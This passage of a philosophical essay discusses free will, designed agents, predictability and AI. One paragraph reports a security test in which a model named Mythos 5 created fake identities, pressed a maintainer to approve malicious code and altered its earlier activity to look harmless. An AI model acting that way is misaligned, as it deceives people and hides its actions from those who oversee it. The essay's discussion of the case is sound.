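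Mickelson gives a third explanation, that Ernie is unfree because he did not create himself, not because of determinism. On this view, Mele's story leads to the same conclusion as the Basic Argument, and Ernie, ordinary people and machines would all be unfree.

### Whether a trained AI is like Ernie

Developers relate to a language model much as Diana relates to Ernie. They want it to behave in certain ways, and they shape its dispositions before it can object. Given the weights, the input text and the random seed, only one output can follow. A company that uses a model often adds its own instructions to the text before the model acts, and these can bias the model's reasoning as the button biases Plum's in Pereboom's first case. The model is worse off than Ernie in one respect, because Diana leaves him alone once she has made him, whereas developers can retrain a model whenever they dislike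 what it does.

But no developer has the foresight of Diana, who knows that Ernie will perform one particular act on one particular day. Developers reward kinds of behaviour over a very large number of examples and cannot predict what the model will do in every situation. The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) note in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that even programmers are often surprised by what their programs do after training. Fourie describes a security test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. People had given the model its goal, but nobody had programmed these steps.

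Whether the lack of foresight matters depends on what is wrong with Ernie's situation. Pereboom thinks the problem is that factors beyond the agent's control determine what he does, which is equally true when nobody foresaw the act.

In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer agrees that the designer's plans make no difference, but he thinks that Ernie can be responsible. He imagines a clinic in which a random-number generator decides which of two women will receive a zygote. A robot with no plans for the future puts it in Mary's womb, and Ernie grows up to perform the same act. Fischer cannot see why Ernie could be responsible in this case but not if Diana had put the same zygote there with detailed intentions, since how Ernie came to exist has nothing to do with how he reasons thirty years later.

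Other philosophers think that a manipulator's intentions matter, perhaps because those intentions make the agent someone's tool. If so, an AI is least like Ernie when it surprises its developers. Oddly, this would mean that Mythos 5 was closer to being free when it deceived a stranger than when it did what its developers intended. That consequence may be tolerable, because acting outside anyone's plan is not enough for freedom, just as a stone that falls without anyone planning it is not free.

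### Running the argument backwards

McKenna distinguishes two ways for a compatibilist to reply. Compatibilists who take the *hard line* do not accept that the designed agent is unfree. Those who take the *soft line* accept that he is unfree but argue that he differs in a relevant way from an ordinary person whose acts are determined. McKenna recommends the hard line where it is available, because opponents can usually repair their story. For example, if a compatibilist objects that the neuroscientists' Plum cannot feel remorse, opponents can change the story so that he can.

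McKenna's own reply starts from Pereboom's fourth case, in which Plum had a normal moral education and can feel guilt, gratitude and resentment. Someone undecided about determinism should regard it as an open question whether this Plum is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, it must also be an open question in the first case, despite the button. McKenna concludes only that Plum is not clearly unfree, which is enough to block an argument that requires a clear verdict. Fischer calls the situation a stalemate, because the verdict depends on which case we consider first.

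Calling this a stalemate may be slightly too generous to compatibilists. Many people feel fairly sure that the neuroscientists' victim is not to blame, and a confident judgement should count for more than an undecided one. McKenna grants that Pereboom gains some advantage from the first case. But if the hard-line reply succeeds, it applies to machines as much as to people, so the fact that engineers designed an AI would not show that it was unfree.

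### Robots with the wrong history

Historical accounts of freedom are less demanding. On these accounts, an agent's present abilities are not enough to make her free, because freedom also depends on how she acquired her values. Mele illustrates this with two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and would defend her new way of life just as sincerely. Mele says that Ann is autonomous, or self-governing, and that Beth is not.

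Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply this to machines. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They still doubt that the robot would be responsible, because programming these traits into it resembles what the brainwashers did to Beth.

Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's condition for holding a value *authentically*. Roughly, a value is not authentically yours if you cannot get rid of it and did not cause that inability yourself. Mele extends the condition to values that someone installs in an agent before it has any control over its own mind. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot that learns must start with some aim, because without one it would do nothing, not even learn. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores the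 system's behaviour. They treat this aim as a desire that the robot did not choose and cannot lose, and conclude that it undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever develops from it.

The reward function is a poor example because developers use it during training to adjust the network, and a trained model can run without it and may have acquired quite different aims. But whatever aims the model has still came from training, so Hakli and Mäkelä could restate their argument in terms of those aims.

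They have a harder time explaining why the argument does not apply to people. They accept that genes and upbringing determine much of human character, but they say the kind of determination is what matters. To show the difference, they describe a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with the killing, gives up almost everything he valued and ends up as a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing the same.

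However, the man's change began with a feeling of discomfort, and he did not choose his capacity to feel it. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that a compelled value need not come from an agent, so it can come from natural selection. Infants dislike pain and seek company from the start. These attitudes guide what they learn, and few people ever lose them completely. If such a starting point undermines a robot's responsibility for what it later becomes, it should undermine the mercenary's too. If he is still responsible because he can revise most of what he developed from that starting point, a robot that could do the same should also be responsible. So their argument may apply to a robot with rigid aims, but not to all robots just because engineers made them.

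Mele's two stories support this reading. Mele specifies that Ernie is able to lose every value he acts on, so Ernie meets the historical condition even though Diana designed him for a purpose.

When the water machine rewrites its goals and drops goal A, it shows that it was able to get rid of A. If it then locks goal B in place, B does not fail Mele's condition, because the machine arranged this itself. But Mele also counts a value as one you cannot lose if your own psychology prevents you from ever bringing about the circumstances in which you could lose it. A superintelligence that always protected its final goal might therefore be unable to lose that goal, even with full access to its own code.

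### What remains without desert

If the sceptics are right, nobody deserves blame, and we would have to give up some familiar practices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, sceptics see no adequate justification for retributive punishment, resentment, indignation, or praise and blame based only on what someone did.

Pereboom keeps much of the rest of our moral practice. He accepts that if determinism is true, it may be unfair to tell a husband who cannot control his abusive behaviour that he ought to have acted differently yesterday. But we can still tell him, as a recommendation, that he ought not to do it again, if he might become able to stop and telling him might help. In his books Pereboom also compares detaining dangerous criminals to quarantine, which protects the public by confining people who have done nothing to deserve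 it.

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky reaches a similar position in his book *Determined* (2023), arguing that every act results from biological and environmental causes that the agent did not control. He has compared a dangerous person to a car with faulty brakes, which has to be kept off the road even though it isn't wicked.

These practices carry over to machines with little change. If a model deceives people, its developers can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off without first deciding whether it could have done otherwise. Telling it that it ought not to deceive people makes sense if the instruction affects what it does. The comparison with quarantine also limits how we may treat those we confine, because we owe reasonable comfort to people who are confined through no fault of their own. Whether we would owe a machine anything similar depends on whether its treatment can matter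 to it, which is separate from whether it has free will.

Scepticism also changes how we see what philosophers call the *responsibility gap*. Hakli and Mäkelä explain that people who hand decisions to a learning machine may no longer control or understand what it does, so it seems unfair to blame them, yet the machine is not a fit target for blame either. They add that a machine that cannot be a moral agent cannot take even a share of the blame as part of a team with people. A sceptic will say that nobody deserved blame before the machines arrived, so the machines have not opened a new gap. The practical question of who should pay for the damage remains. Making developers pay may lead them to take more care, whether or not they deserve blame. Fourie points out that the law can treat something as an agent without treating it as a *moral* agent, as it does when someone sues a company. He regards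 giving an individual AI system that status as controversial, but it would not require the system to deserve anything.

People may find it hard to live by these conclusions. In an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, Strawson says he thinks the impossibility of free will can be proved with complete certainty, but that he can't really accept it himself. Outside the cake shop, the choice still feels up to him. He leaves open whether any rational and self-aware agent must experience its choices this way. A superintelligence that could trace each of its decisions back through its training might not, and it might find the Basic Argument much easier to believe than we do.

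## The view that free will is several questions, not one

Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics give different answers to the question of whether an agent is free, but they mostly agree that it is one question. Some artificial intelligence researchers came to doubt this when they thought about how to build an agent and found several separate questions, some of them fairly easy.

### Sloman's list

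The philosopher Aaron Sloman set out this view in "How to dispose of the free will issue", published in the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter for AI researchers. He accepted that "free will" has ordinary uses. If a friend asks whether you went to a party of your own free will or because your sister made you, you can answer without any opinion about determinism, since you are only saying whether you were influenced in a certain way. Sloman objected to the assumption that a clear line separates systems that choose freely from those that don't. An engineer who designs a robot in detail has to make many smaller decisions, but never has to decide whether to give it free will. Evolution has probably tried more than one option for several of those smaller decisions.

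Sloman gave a dozen examples. Some agents can hold several motives at once and compare them, while others have only one. In some agents every motive serves a single top-level goal, such as winning a game, while others have independent sources of motivation, such as thirst, curiosity and political ambition. Experience may change these sources, or they may stay the same for life. An agent may be able to examine and revise them deliberately, or they may change only as a side effect, as in addiction. A designer may also build in concern for the well-being of others, as evolution seems to have done with parents.

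We can apply five of these distinctions to a thermostat, a language-model agent that manages someone's correspondence, and a superintelligent machine that runs a city's water supply. Suppose the last machine's only final goal is steady water pressure, and it can rewrite its own code.

| Design question | Thermostat | Language-model agent | Superintelligent water machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
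| Can it compare several motives? | No | Yes, such as a user's request and the developer's rules | Yes, among its subgoals |
| Do its motives have independent sources? | No | Arguably: its training, the company's instructions and the user | No, they all serve steady pressure |
| Does experience change those sources? | No | Not its training, because its weights stay constant during use | Only if it rewrites itself |
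| Can it examine and revise its motives? | No | It can describe them, perhaps wrongly, but cannot alter its weights | Yes, but it has reason to leave its final goal alone |
| Does it have built-in concern for others? | No | Developers try to train this into it | No |

The thermostat gets a "no" on every row, so few people argue about it. The other two are harder to rank. The water machine has more power over its own motives than any person has, but those motives all come from one goal. The language-model agent has more varied motives but little power over where they come from. Sloman would say that both are free in some senses and not in others. He wrote these senses as free(1), free(2) and so on, and he thought that when something is free in one sense but not another, the question of whether it is *really* free has no answer. He compared this to asking whether a virus is alive. The word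 "life" is precise enough to tell mice from stones, but not to settle every case a biologist can describe.

Sloman also noted that keeping information in a write-protected area is different from having no means of changing it. A language model's weights are like write-protected information, because its developers can change them but do not normally give the model access. They could grant that access without making the model more intelligent. So a machine might gain one of Sloman's freedoms if its permissions changed, and a superintelligence without those permissions would lack it.

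McCarthy agreed that free will comes in different kinds, but he still wanted engineers to design it into robots. According to *Fisher's Argument*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, Sloman and the philosopher Margaret Boden had each claimed that AI gives us a new understanding of free action that no longer conflicts with scientific knowledge. Fisher replied that nothing in AI can remove this conflict, because science requires events to be necessary, whereas free action requires that something else be possible.

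Sloman could add Fisher's distinction to his list, since the past fixes the choices of some possible agents and may not fix those of others. But he would then have to show that this distinction matters no more than the rest, which the list doesn't do. The comparison with life is also limited, because biologists lose little by not deciding whether viruses are alive, but a judge who has to sentence a thief needs to know which of Sloman's distinctions, if any, bears on blame.

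### Where the sense of a problem comes from

Sloman's list does not explain why people keep feeling that there is one further question. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, treats this feeling as the thing to explain. He points out that even a perfect proof that free will is impossible would not explain why people think they have it. An evolutionary story in which believers were more optimistic and left more children would suggest why the brain produces an illusion, but not how. Yudkowsky asks for a step-by-step account of the thinking that gives rise to the dispute, and he says that a successful account should leave no feeling of an unanswered question.

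His own account, in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), starts from simple planning programs. Given a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, such a program searches for a series of actions that leads to the goal. One method works forward from the starting state and labels a state "reachable" once the program has found a route to it. The program counts its own basic actions as reachable from the outset, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through.

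Suppose a pump fails and the water machine can open another valve, draw on a second reservoir or wait. It calculates that these would restore 90, 97 and 40 per cent of normal pressure, so it draws on the second reservoir. If its program is deterministic, it was always going to do that. But to choose by its usual method, it first had to suppose that it took each of the three actions and work out what would follow, and while it did so it had to treat all three as things it could do.

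Yudkowsky thinks that human brains plan in a similar way, and that "I could do this" is how it feels to have found a course of action and not yet ruled it out. "Could" describes the state of the search, but people mistake it for a feature of the world. They take determinism to mean that all their actions except one are impossible, which seems to contradict something they can feel. Yudkowsky sees no contradiction, because "I could jump off that cliff" means that I would jump if I chose to, and this can be true even if it is physically impossible for my brain to make that choice.

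McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, gives a similar explanation. A deterministic mechanism makes the choice, but it uses a non-deterministic theory to generate the options. The agent can also observe the stage at which it has identified its options, and McCarthy thinks this produces the sensation of freedom.

Both accounts are inferences from how programs plan to how brains might, and neither is based on experiments with people. Still, it is hard to see how anything could deliberate without treating several options as open. We would therefore feel that our options were open even if determinism were true, so the feeling is poor evidence against it.

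However, Yudkowsky's "could" comes with the condition "if I wanted", so it faces a problem in the case of Luke, who would go outside if he chose to but is too agoraphobic to choose it. Yudkowsky may have explained why going outside can seem like an option for Luke, but not whether we may blame him for staying in. In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles says people often confuse this kind of conditional account with another defence of compatibilism, which he thinks philosophers underrate. List's argument about the judge and the murderer is a defence of this second kind, because it appeals to the context in which we say "could", not to what would have happened if the murderer had chosen differently.

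Part of the puzzle also concerns the source of a decision rather than its openness. In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), Yudkowsky describes someone who hesitates outside a burning orphanage and then runs in to rescue a toddler. Some philosophers say that she must be the *ultimate* source of her decision, and that it is not enough for her fear and empathy to produce it. A planner's labels do not explain why anyone would demand this. Even if psychologists did explain the demand, a philosopher could still hold that it is unfair to blame people who do not meet it.

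### Whether machines would share the puzzle

If ordinary planning produces the puzzle, machines that plan might face it too. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that intelligent machines would be "as confused and as stubborn as men" about free will and consciousness. He observed that when people thoroughly understand a program, they feel no urge to say it has a will. When they understand it less well, they fill the gaps with notions such as volition. Our everyday models of our own higher activities have many such gaps. As Minsky says, people can't explain how free will differs from random whim, but they feel strongly that it does. A machine with an equally incomplete model of itself might fill the gaps in the same way.

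The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum reached a related conclusion about their Conscious Turing Machine. Their argument relies on the limited time and memory of any real machine. Even in a deterministic world, such a machine cannot know which chess move it will choose until it has done the calculation. Until then, it has good reason to regard several moves as open. Its belief that it is free is correct if "free" means that its own calculation will settle the move and that it does not yet know the result, but wrong if "free" means that the past leaves the result undecided.

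Language models cannot confirm Minsky's prediction, because they learned from text in which people discuss free will and may sound puzzled only because people do. A system that raised the puzzle after training without any human talk of free will would be stronger evidence. It would have to treat several actions as open to it, recognise that its program and inputs fix what it will do, and find these hard to reconcile. Asking "which of these should I do?" would not be enough, since any planner has to settle that. Researchers could also train a second system that reacts to its surroundings without planning. If only the planner raised the puzzle, that would support Yudkowsky's explanation.

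A positive result would show that the puzzle does not depend on human religion, law or philosophy, but not that the system was free. Minsky and Yudkowsky both give reasons to expect the same confusion in a machine that is not free. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the system might have no model of itself to be confused about, or might be a superintelligence that understands itself too well to be confused.

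The main practical difficulty is removing ideas about free will from the training material. Deleting the phrase "free will" would not be enough, because people express the same ideas whenever they make excuses, regret a decision or tell someone "you could have called". If researchers removed all of that, the system might lack the words to state the puzzle. They could instead train a system in a simulated world without human text, but they would then need some way to recognise the puzzle in its behaviour. Neither Minsky's prediction nor the Blums' theoretical machine provides a test of this kind.

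A test for free will itself, as opposed to puzzlement about it, may be impossible. Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, imagines testing an alien, so that our prejudices about who has free will do not decide the result. He concludes that no conceivable test could tell an agent with undetermined free will from a complicated automaton. Engineers can at least restore a computer to an earlier state and see whether it does the same thing again. But if it did something else, they would still not know whether it had chosen freely or contained a random component.

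### Banning the words

Sloman thinks that people who ask whether something is really free have no question left. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to check this for any two people who disagree. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. In an example he takes from the philosopher William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people see the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

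Chalmers's test has three steps.

1. Ban the disputed term.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of what they were originally disputing.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it probably was.

Whether a dispute about free will is only about words can depend on who is having it. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen disagree about free will because they disagree about moral responsibility, but that Pereboom and the compatibilist J. J. C. Smart may agree about responsibility and merely use "free will" differently.

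List and Pereboom make a useful test case, since List thinks people have free will and Pereboom denies that they have the kind basic desert requires. Suppose a woman steals a coat in a world where physics is deterministic, and neither philosopher may use the words "free will". Did her intention make a difference to what she did? List says yes, and Pereboom need not deny it, since his Professor Plum also acts on his own desires and responds to reasons. Could she have refrained, given her capacities as an agent? List says yes, provided her psychology did not settle the matter, and Pereboom can accept this as a legitimate use of "could". Was any other outcome possible, given the exact state of every particle? Both say no. Does she deserve to suffer for the theft, even if punishing her would do no good? Pereboom says no. List's three conditions do not cover this question, because he separates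 free will from responsibility.

Much of their dispute therefore looks verbal. Chalmers would introduce two new terms, "freedom1" for the control that List describes and "freedom2" for the control that basic desert requires. Both sides could then agree that people have freedom1 and that freedom1 is not enough for anyone to deserve blame. If List also claimed that a thief with freedom1 and a normal understanding of morality deserves to suffer, they would have a real dispute, but they could state it without mentioning free will.

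There is even less to dispute about the factory's purchasing program. List might say that it had free will, and Pereboom that it did not, but neither has any reason to think that it deserves to suffer for buying the wrong bearings, because it does not understand morality. The question of desert would arise again for a machine that understood morality as well as an adult does.

Balaguer, in *Free will as an open scientific problem*, also recommends setting the ordinary word aside. He would ask separately about "Humean freedom", which is roughly the ability to act as one chooses, and "L-freedom", the undetermined but controlled choice that libertarians believe in. This leaves the factual question of whether people's decisions are undetermined in the right way. We mostly know the answer for conventional computers, because engineers build them to be deterministic.

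### What remains after every clarification

Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. The dispute about desert is harder to end. Suppose we ban "deserve" as well as "free will". Pereboom can say that it is never fair to make someone suffer simply because of what she did, and an opponent can say that it sometimes is. If we ban "fair", they can use "ought". After a few more bans, they will have no moral words left to state their disagreement, though both will know that they still disagree.

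Chalmers calls this a *bedrock* dispute. The two sides cannot restate their disagreement in other words because the concept is too basic to explain in simpler terms, so their failure to do so does not show that the dispute is verbal. He thinks this defence rarely applies. For example, if two people agreed on everything else about a vehicle but still argued about whether it was a car, they would only be arguing about a word. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against philosophers who deny that some concepts are more basic than others. But those philosophers would still have to choose whether to punish the thief for its own sake.

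The dispute about ultimate control also remains, though much of it is about whether people deserve praise or blame. Kane and Galen Strawson could agree on every event in the brain of the woman who must choose between her meeting and the man in the alley, and still disagree about whether she is responsible for her choice.

Deciding what "free will" means would not settle these disputes. Chalmers notes that someone might want to use the term for a kind of freedom we have, because it helps us judge actions, or reserve it for a kind we lack, to weaken support for retributive punishment. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, examines the idea that working out what the term refers to can help us decide whether to keep our practices of blame. She argues that even the recent work on reference most favourable to giving up these practices offers little support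 for giving them up.

Suppose the water machine understands morality and knowingly cuts off a hospital's water to keep the pressure steady elsewhere. Its engineers might be able to answer every question on Sloman's list, including which motives it compared and whether it could have revised its goal. They would then know how to prevent it from doing this again. But they could not determine from its design alone whether it deserved to suffer for what it did.

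## Whether being predictable to a stronger mind removes freedom

A superintelligence might predict a person's choices far more reliably than her friends can, and a still stronger machine might predict the superintelligence's. If someone else can know what an agent will do before she decides, it may seem that she never had a choice.

### Dennett's Martians

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagines Martians so intelligent that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict everything we do from physics alone. They see Wall Street as huge numbers of particles in motion, and they never have to suppose that anyone there believes or wants anything.

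This is awkward for List, who denies that the chess program has free will because we can explain its moves without mentioning choice. The Martians can explain our actions without mentioning choice too, so by the same standard they could deny that we have free will. Whether we were free would then depend on who was explaining our behavior.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose a stockbroker decides to buy 500 shares in General Motors and phones in the order. The Martians can predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But he could have dialled with a different finger or used different words, and the market would have reacted the same way. A Martian who did not see that all these movements amount to the same order would have missed the pattern. Dennett adds that the Martians are able to see such patterns in us, because they make theories and talk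 to each other, and so must already treat one another as having beliefs.

List, though, treats the need to explain something as an agent only as evidence that it is one, much as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive. On this view, the Martians merely lack a piece of evidence that we have. List still has to say what this need is evidence of. Dennett's pattern is a good candidate because whether the order goes through depends on the broker's intention rather than his exact movements, as List's condition of causal control requires.

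The comparison with the chess program also fails. We can explain the program's play with a short rule about positions and moves that leaves out nothing of interest, so we don't need to follow electrons through the computer. The Martians have no such rule for the broker. For a superintelligence to see us as we see the chess program, it would need a short rule that predicted a person's action from her situation without tracking her beliefs and desires. It might well find one for her reflexes and some of her habits. But a rule that predicted her answer to a job offer unlike any she has had before would probably have to represent her reasons. This is a guess about people, and if it is wrong, List's case for human free will is much weaker.

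### A forecast that the agent can read

Even the Martians could not always give us a true forecast of our own decisions. Suppose the factory's purchasing program reads a forecast of its own decision before it accepts or refuses an offer. Let *f* be the forecast and *r*(*f*) the program's decision after reading it, with 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing. The forecast is true only if *r*(*f*) = *f*. If the program always does the opposite of what it reads, then *r*(*f*) = 1 − *f*. A true forecast would then require *f* = 1 − *f*, so *f* would have to be one half, which is neither accepting nor refusing. Every forecast shown to this program is therefore false.

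There are only four ways in which a program's decision can depend on such a forecast.

| Response to the forecast | After reading "accept" | After reading "refuse" | Forecasts that come true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it and accepts | Accepts | Accepts | "Accept" |
| Ignores it and refuses | Refuses | Refuses | "Refuse" |
| Complies | Accepts | Refuses | Either |
| Defies it | Refuses | Accepts | Neither |

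If the program complies, the forecaster is really making the decision herself, since whatever she announces will come true.

She might try to predict a defiant program by announcing a probability. If the program reads that it will accept with probability *p*, and then accepts with probability 1 − *p*, a forecast of 50 per cent is correct. More generally, some forecast is always correct if the program's response varies continuously with *p*. But the program can make every forecast wrong by accepting whenever *p* is below one half and refusing otherwise.

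However intelligent a forecaster is, she can't announce a true forecast to an agent that always does the opposite of what she announces. But we can learn little about freedom from this proof, because a simple device can behave the same way. An engineer could use a light sensor and a switch to build a lamp that turns off when the sensor detects a signal meaning "on" and turns on when it detects no signal.

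Nayakar and Srikanth go further, offering another argument that no algorithm can predict every agent. They argue that an agent who believes a forecast of her action can falsify it, so the forecast is sure to come true only if she disbelieves it. But then she disbelieves a truth, which they regard as a kind of inconsistency. However, being wrong about a fact doesn't make someone inconsistent, and nobody has to tell her the forecast.

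### Secret forecasts

Aaronson describes how a forecaster, Alice, could prove to Bob that she knew what he would do. She could seal her forecast in an envelope that he opens after he has acted, or send it to him encrypted and give him the key later. Aaronson thinks that if she were reliably right, Bob's idea of himself would probably change as radically as if she had told him beforehand.

Philosophers debated in the 1960s what such a forecast would mean for Bob. Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, argued in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960) that even a perfect forecast would leave Bob's choice open from his own point of view. Alice bases her forecast on the state of Bob's brain. If Bob believed the forecast, his brain would change, and the forecast might no longer hold. Alice might find another forecast that would be true if Bob believed it, but its truth would then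 depend on his believing it, so he would not be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that before Bob decides, there is no forecast he would be wrong to reject.

This seems right about what Bob ought to believe. It is less helpful against an incompatibilist, who wants to know whether Bob could have done anything other than what Alice wrote down.

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that even a secret forecast could fail. Suppose that Bob wants above all to avoid doing what Alice predicts, and that he has the same data, knowledge of the laws of nature and calculating power as she has. He can then work out her forecast and do something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that Scriven had overlooked how long the calculations take. To finish her forecast, Alice has to calculate for longer than Bob does, because his calculation is part of what she is predicting. Bob likewise has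 to calculate for longer than Alice to work out her forecast, so either of them could have enough time, but not both.

If Alice is a superintelligence and Bob is human, Alice will almost certainly finish her calculation and Bob will not finish his. Scriven's argument therefore doesn't show that anyone could avoid being predicted by a much stronger mind. The argument is stronger for two equally powerful superintelligences, because neither could count on predicting the other if the other was trying to prevent it.

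### Whether there is a short cut past deciding

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) uses results from computer science to make the point about time precise. He considers programs that must answer "yes" or "no" within a time limit, where silence counts as "no". Suppose a forecaster could work out any such program's answer within the same limit. Then the program in Nayakar and Srikanth's proof, which runs the forecaster on itself and gives the opposite answer, would also finish in time, and the forecaster would be wrong about it. So any method that works for every program must sometimes take longer than the program it predicts.

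Lloyd applies this to agents who ask about their own future decisions. In general, an agent has no quicker way to find out what it will decide than to make the decision. This holds for a superintelligence too. Making it a thousand times faster at forecasting would also make it a thousand times faster at deciding, so forecasting its decisions would still generally be no quicker than making them. It might have shortcuts for many of its decisions, but no single method could be a shortcut for all of them.

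An agent can sometimes know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process, so Lloyd overstates the theorem when he says she can't. His own example shows this. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew he would, and he could have known too by remembering what he had ordered before.

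The theorem also does little to show that others can't predict an agent. Aaronson points out that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to simulate him. A lack of information about him might stop her, but that is a matter of physics.

Lloyd's test consists of four questions that a system puts to itself.

1. Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
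2. Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A system that can truthfully answer "yes" to the first three questions and "no" to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system seems to qualify, since it assigns memory to itself and to other programs and has to run its algorithms to find out what it will decide. But an operating system probably has no beliefs about free will. Not knowing what it will decide may be necessary for a system to believe it has free will, but not sufficient.

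Lloyd's test checks whether an agent believes it is free, which doesn't settle whether it is. He says compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them to explain the illusion of free will.

### How well language models predict themselves

The theorem doesn't establish how much any actual system knows about its own behaviour. Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues investigated this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They described a prompt to a language model and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained the model to predict itself, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly a little under half the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour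 correctly a little under a third of the time. When the researchers deliberately changed how a model behaved, its predictions about itself remained fairly accurate. They could not get the same results on more complex tasks.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences and words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect answers from another model with nearly the same knowledge to match them.

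The two results may be compatible, because only Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, so they don't show how well a superintelligence would know itself. If the first result is right, a system can have some access to the causes of its behaviour that an outsider lacks, even when the outsider is more capable. But this advantage would disappear if the outsider could give the same prompt to a copy of the system.

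### Whose decision a simulation makes

If someone can predict an agent by running a copy of it, does the copy make the original's deliberation pointless? Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, consider John, an emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he remembers travelling in Vietnam and makes pho. One night scientists scan his apartment, including his brain, and lock a computer in a safe, where it will simulate everything they scanned. They later open the safe and show John that the computer arrived at the same breakfast he chose. They tell him that his thoughts that morning did not influence his decision, because the computer needed only the state of his apartment the night before.

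Krumm and Müller argue that it makes no difference whether the computer finishes before breakfast or a year later, so they think arguments like Lloyd's address the wrong question. They care about what had to happen inside the safe. If the computer could have reached the right answer by a completely unrelated method, John would have reason to worry. But if every successful simulation had to represent his memory of his wife and the emotions that came with it, those thoughts were indispensable. Krumm and Müller suggest identifying John with the relevant structures in his brain rather than the matter it is made of. On that view, the safe contained another representation of John, and his own process made the decision there too. They call this *computational sourcehood*.

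They conjecture that it is common. For a large class of programs, they think, any general-purpose computer that reproduces a program's outputs must usually pass through copies of the program's successive states. The general-purpose machines in textbooks work this way. They look up the program's next instruction, carry it out and repeat.

This is hard to turn into something mathematicians could prove, partly because some programs do unnecessary calculations. If a program calculates an enormous prime number and then outputs nothing, a simulator that recognises the program can skip the calculation. Krumm and Müller therefore exclude such programs.

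It is harder to say when a simulator contains a copy of a program's states. Krumm and Müller first thought that a simple procedure should be able to read those states off the simulator. But this test would accept a machine that only stored the input and counted the steps, because the procedure could then do the whole simulation itself. It would also reject a simulator that went through every step of the program but kept nearly all its memory encrypted. Krumm and Müller now think the procedure has to preserve structure, so that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the simulator. They have not found a rigorous definition of "similar", and the conjecture remains unproved.

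Even without a proof, the thought experiment is an adequate reply to the scientists. John's thoughts may have influenced the outcome even though it was settled the night before, because it may have been settled by way of those thoughts. The thought experiment is not an adequate reply to a sceptic such as Galen Strawson, who would say that John did not choose to be the kind of person who has those thoughts. Computational sourcehood is also not enough for free will, because a program that simulates the weather might have that kind of sourcehood too.

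Most of our predictions about each other involve no simulation in this sense. List prefers not to drink alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order something else at a restaurant. He thinks the choice is still up to him, and that agents are often predictable because they act for reasons others can understand. His friends don't simulate him, but their prediction still depends on his reasons. It would be more disturbing if they could predict his order from the colour of the menu, whatever he preferred. A superintelligence might predict us in either way, and only the second would suggest that our reasons made no difference.

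### Whether anyone could build the predictor

Aaronson also thinks that a perfect predictor of a person would amount to a second copy of her, but he finds this troubling. He distinguishes two forms of compatibilism. *Weak compatibilism* holds that a person can have free will in a universe governed by impersonal laws. *Strong compatibilism* holds that she can have it even if a machine predicts all her choices and she can check its predictions afterwards. The machine may give probabilities where physics rules out certainty, as long as they are as accurate as physics allows.

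Aaronson accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one. If an outsider could predict a system completely, he sees no reason to say it has free will, since we would fully understand what made it work. He allows the outsider any technology that the laws of physics permit, provided it does not destroy the person.

Scientists are nowhere near building such a machine for people. Aaronson cites an experiment in which brain scans predicted which of two buttons a person would press, four seconds or more in advance, but were right only about 60 per cent of the time. He once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next from patterns in their earlier presses, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time.

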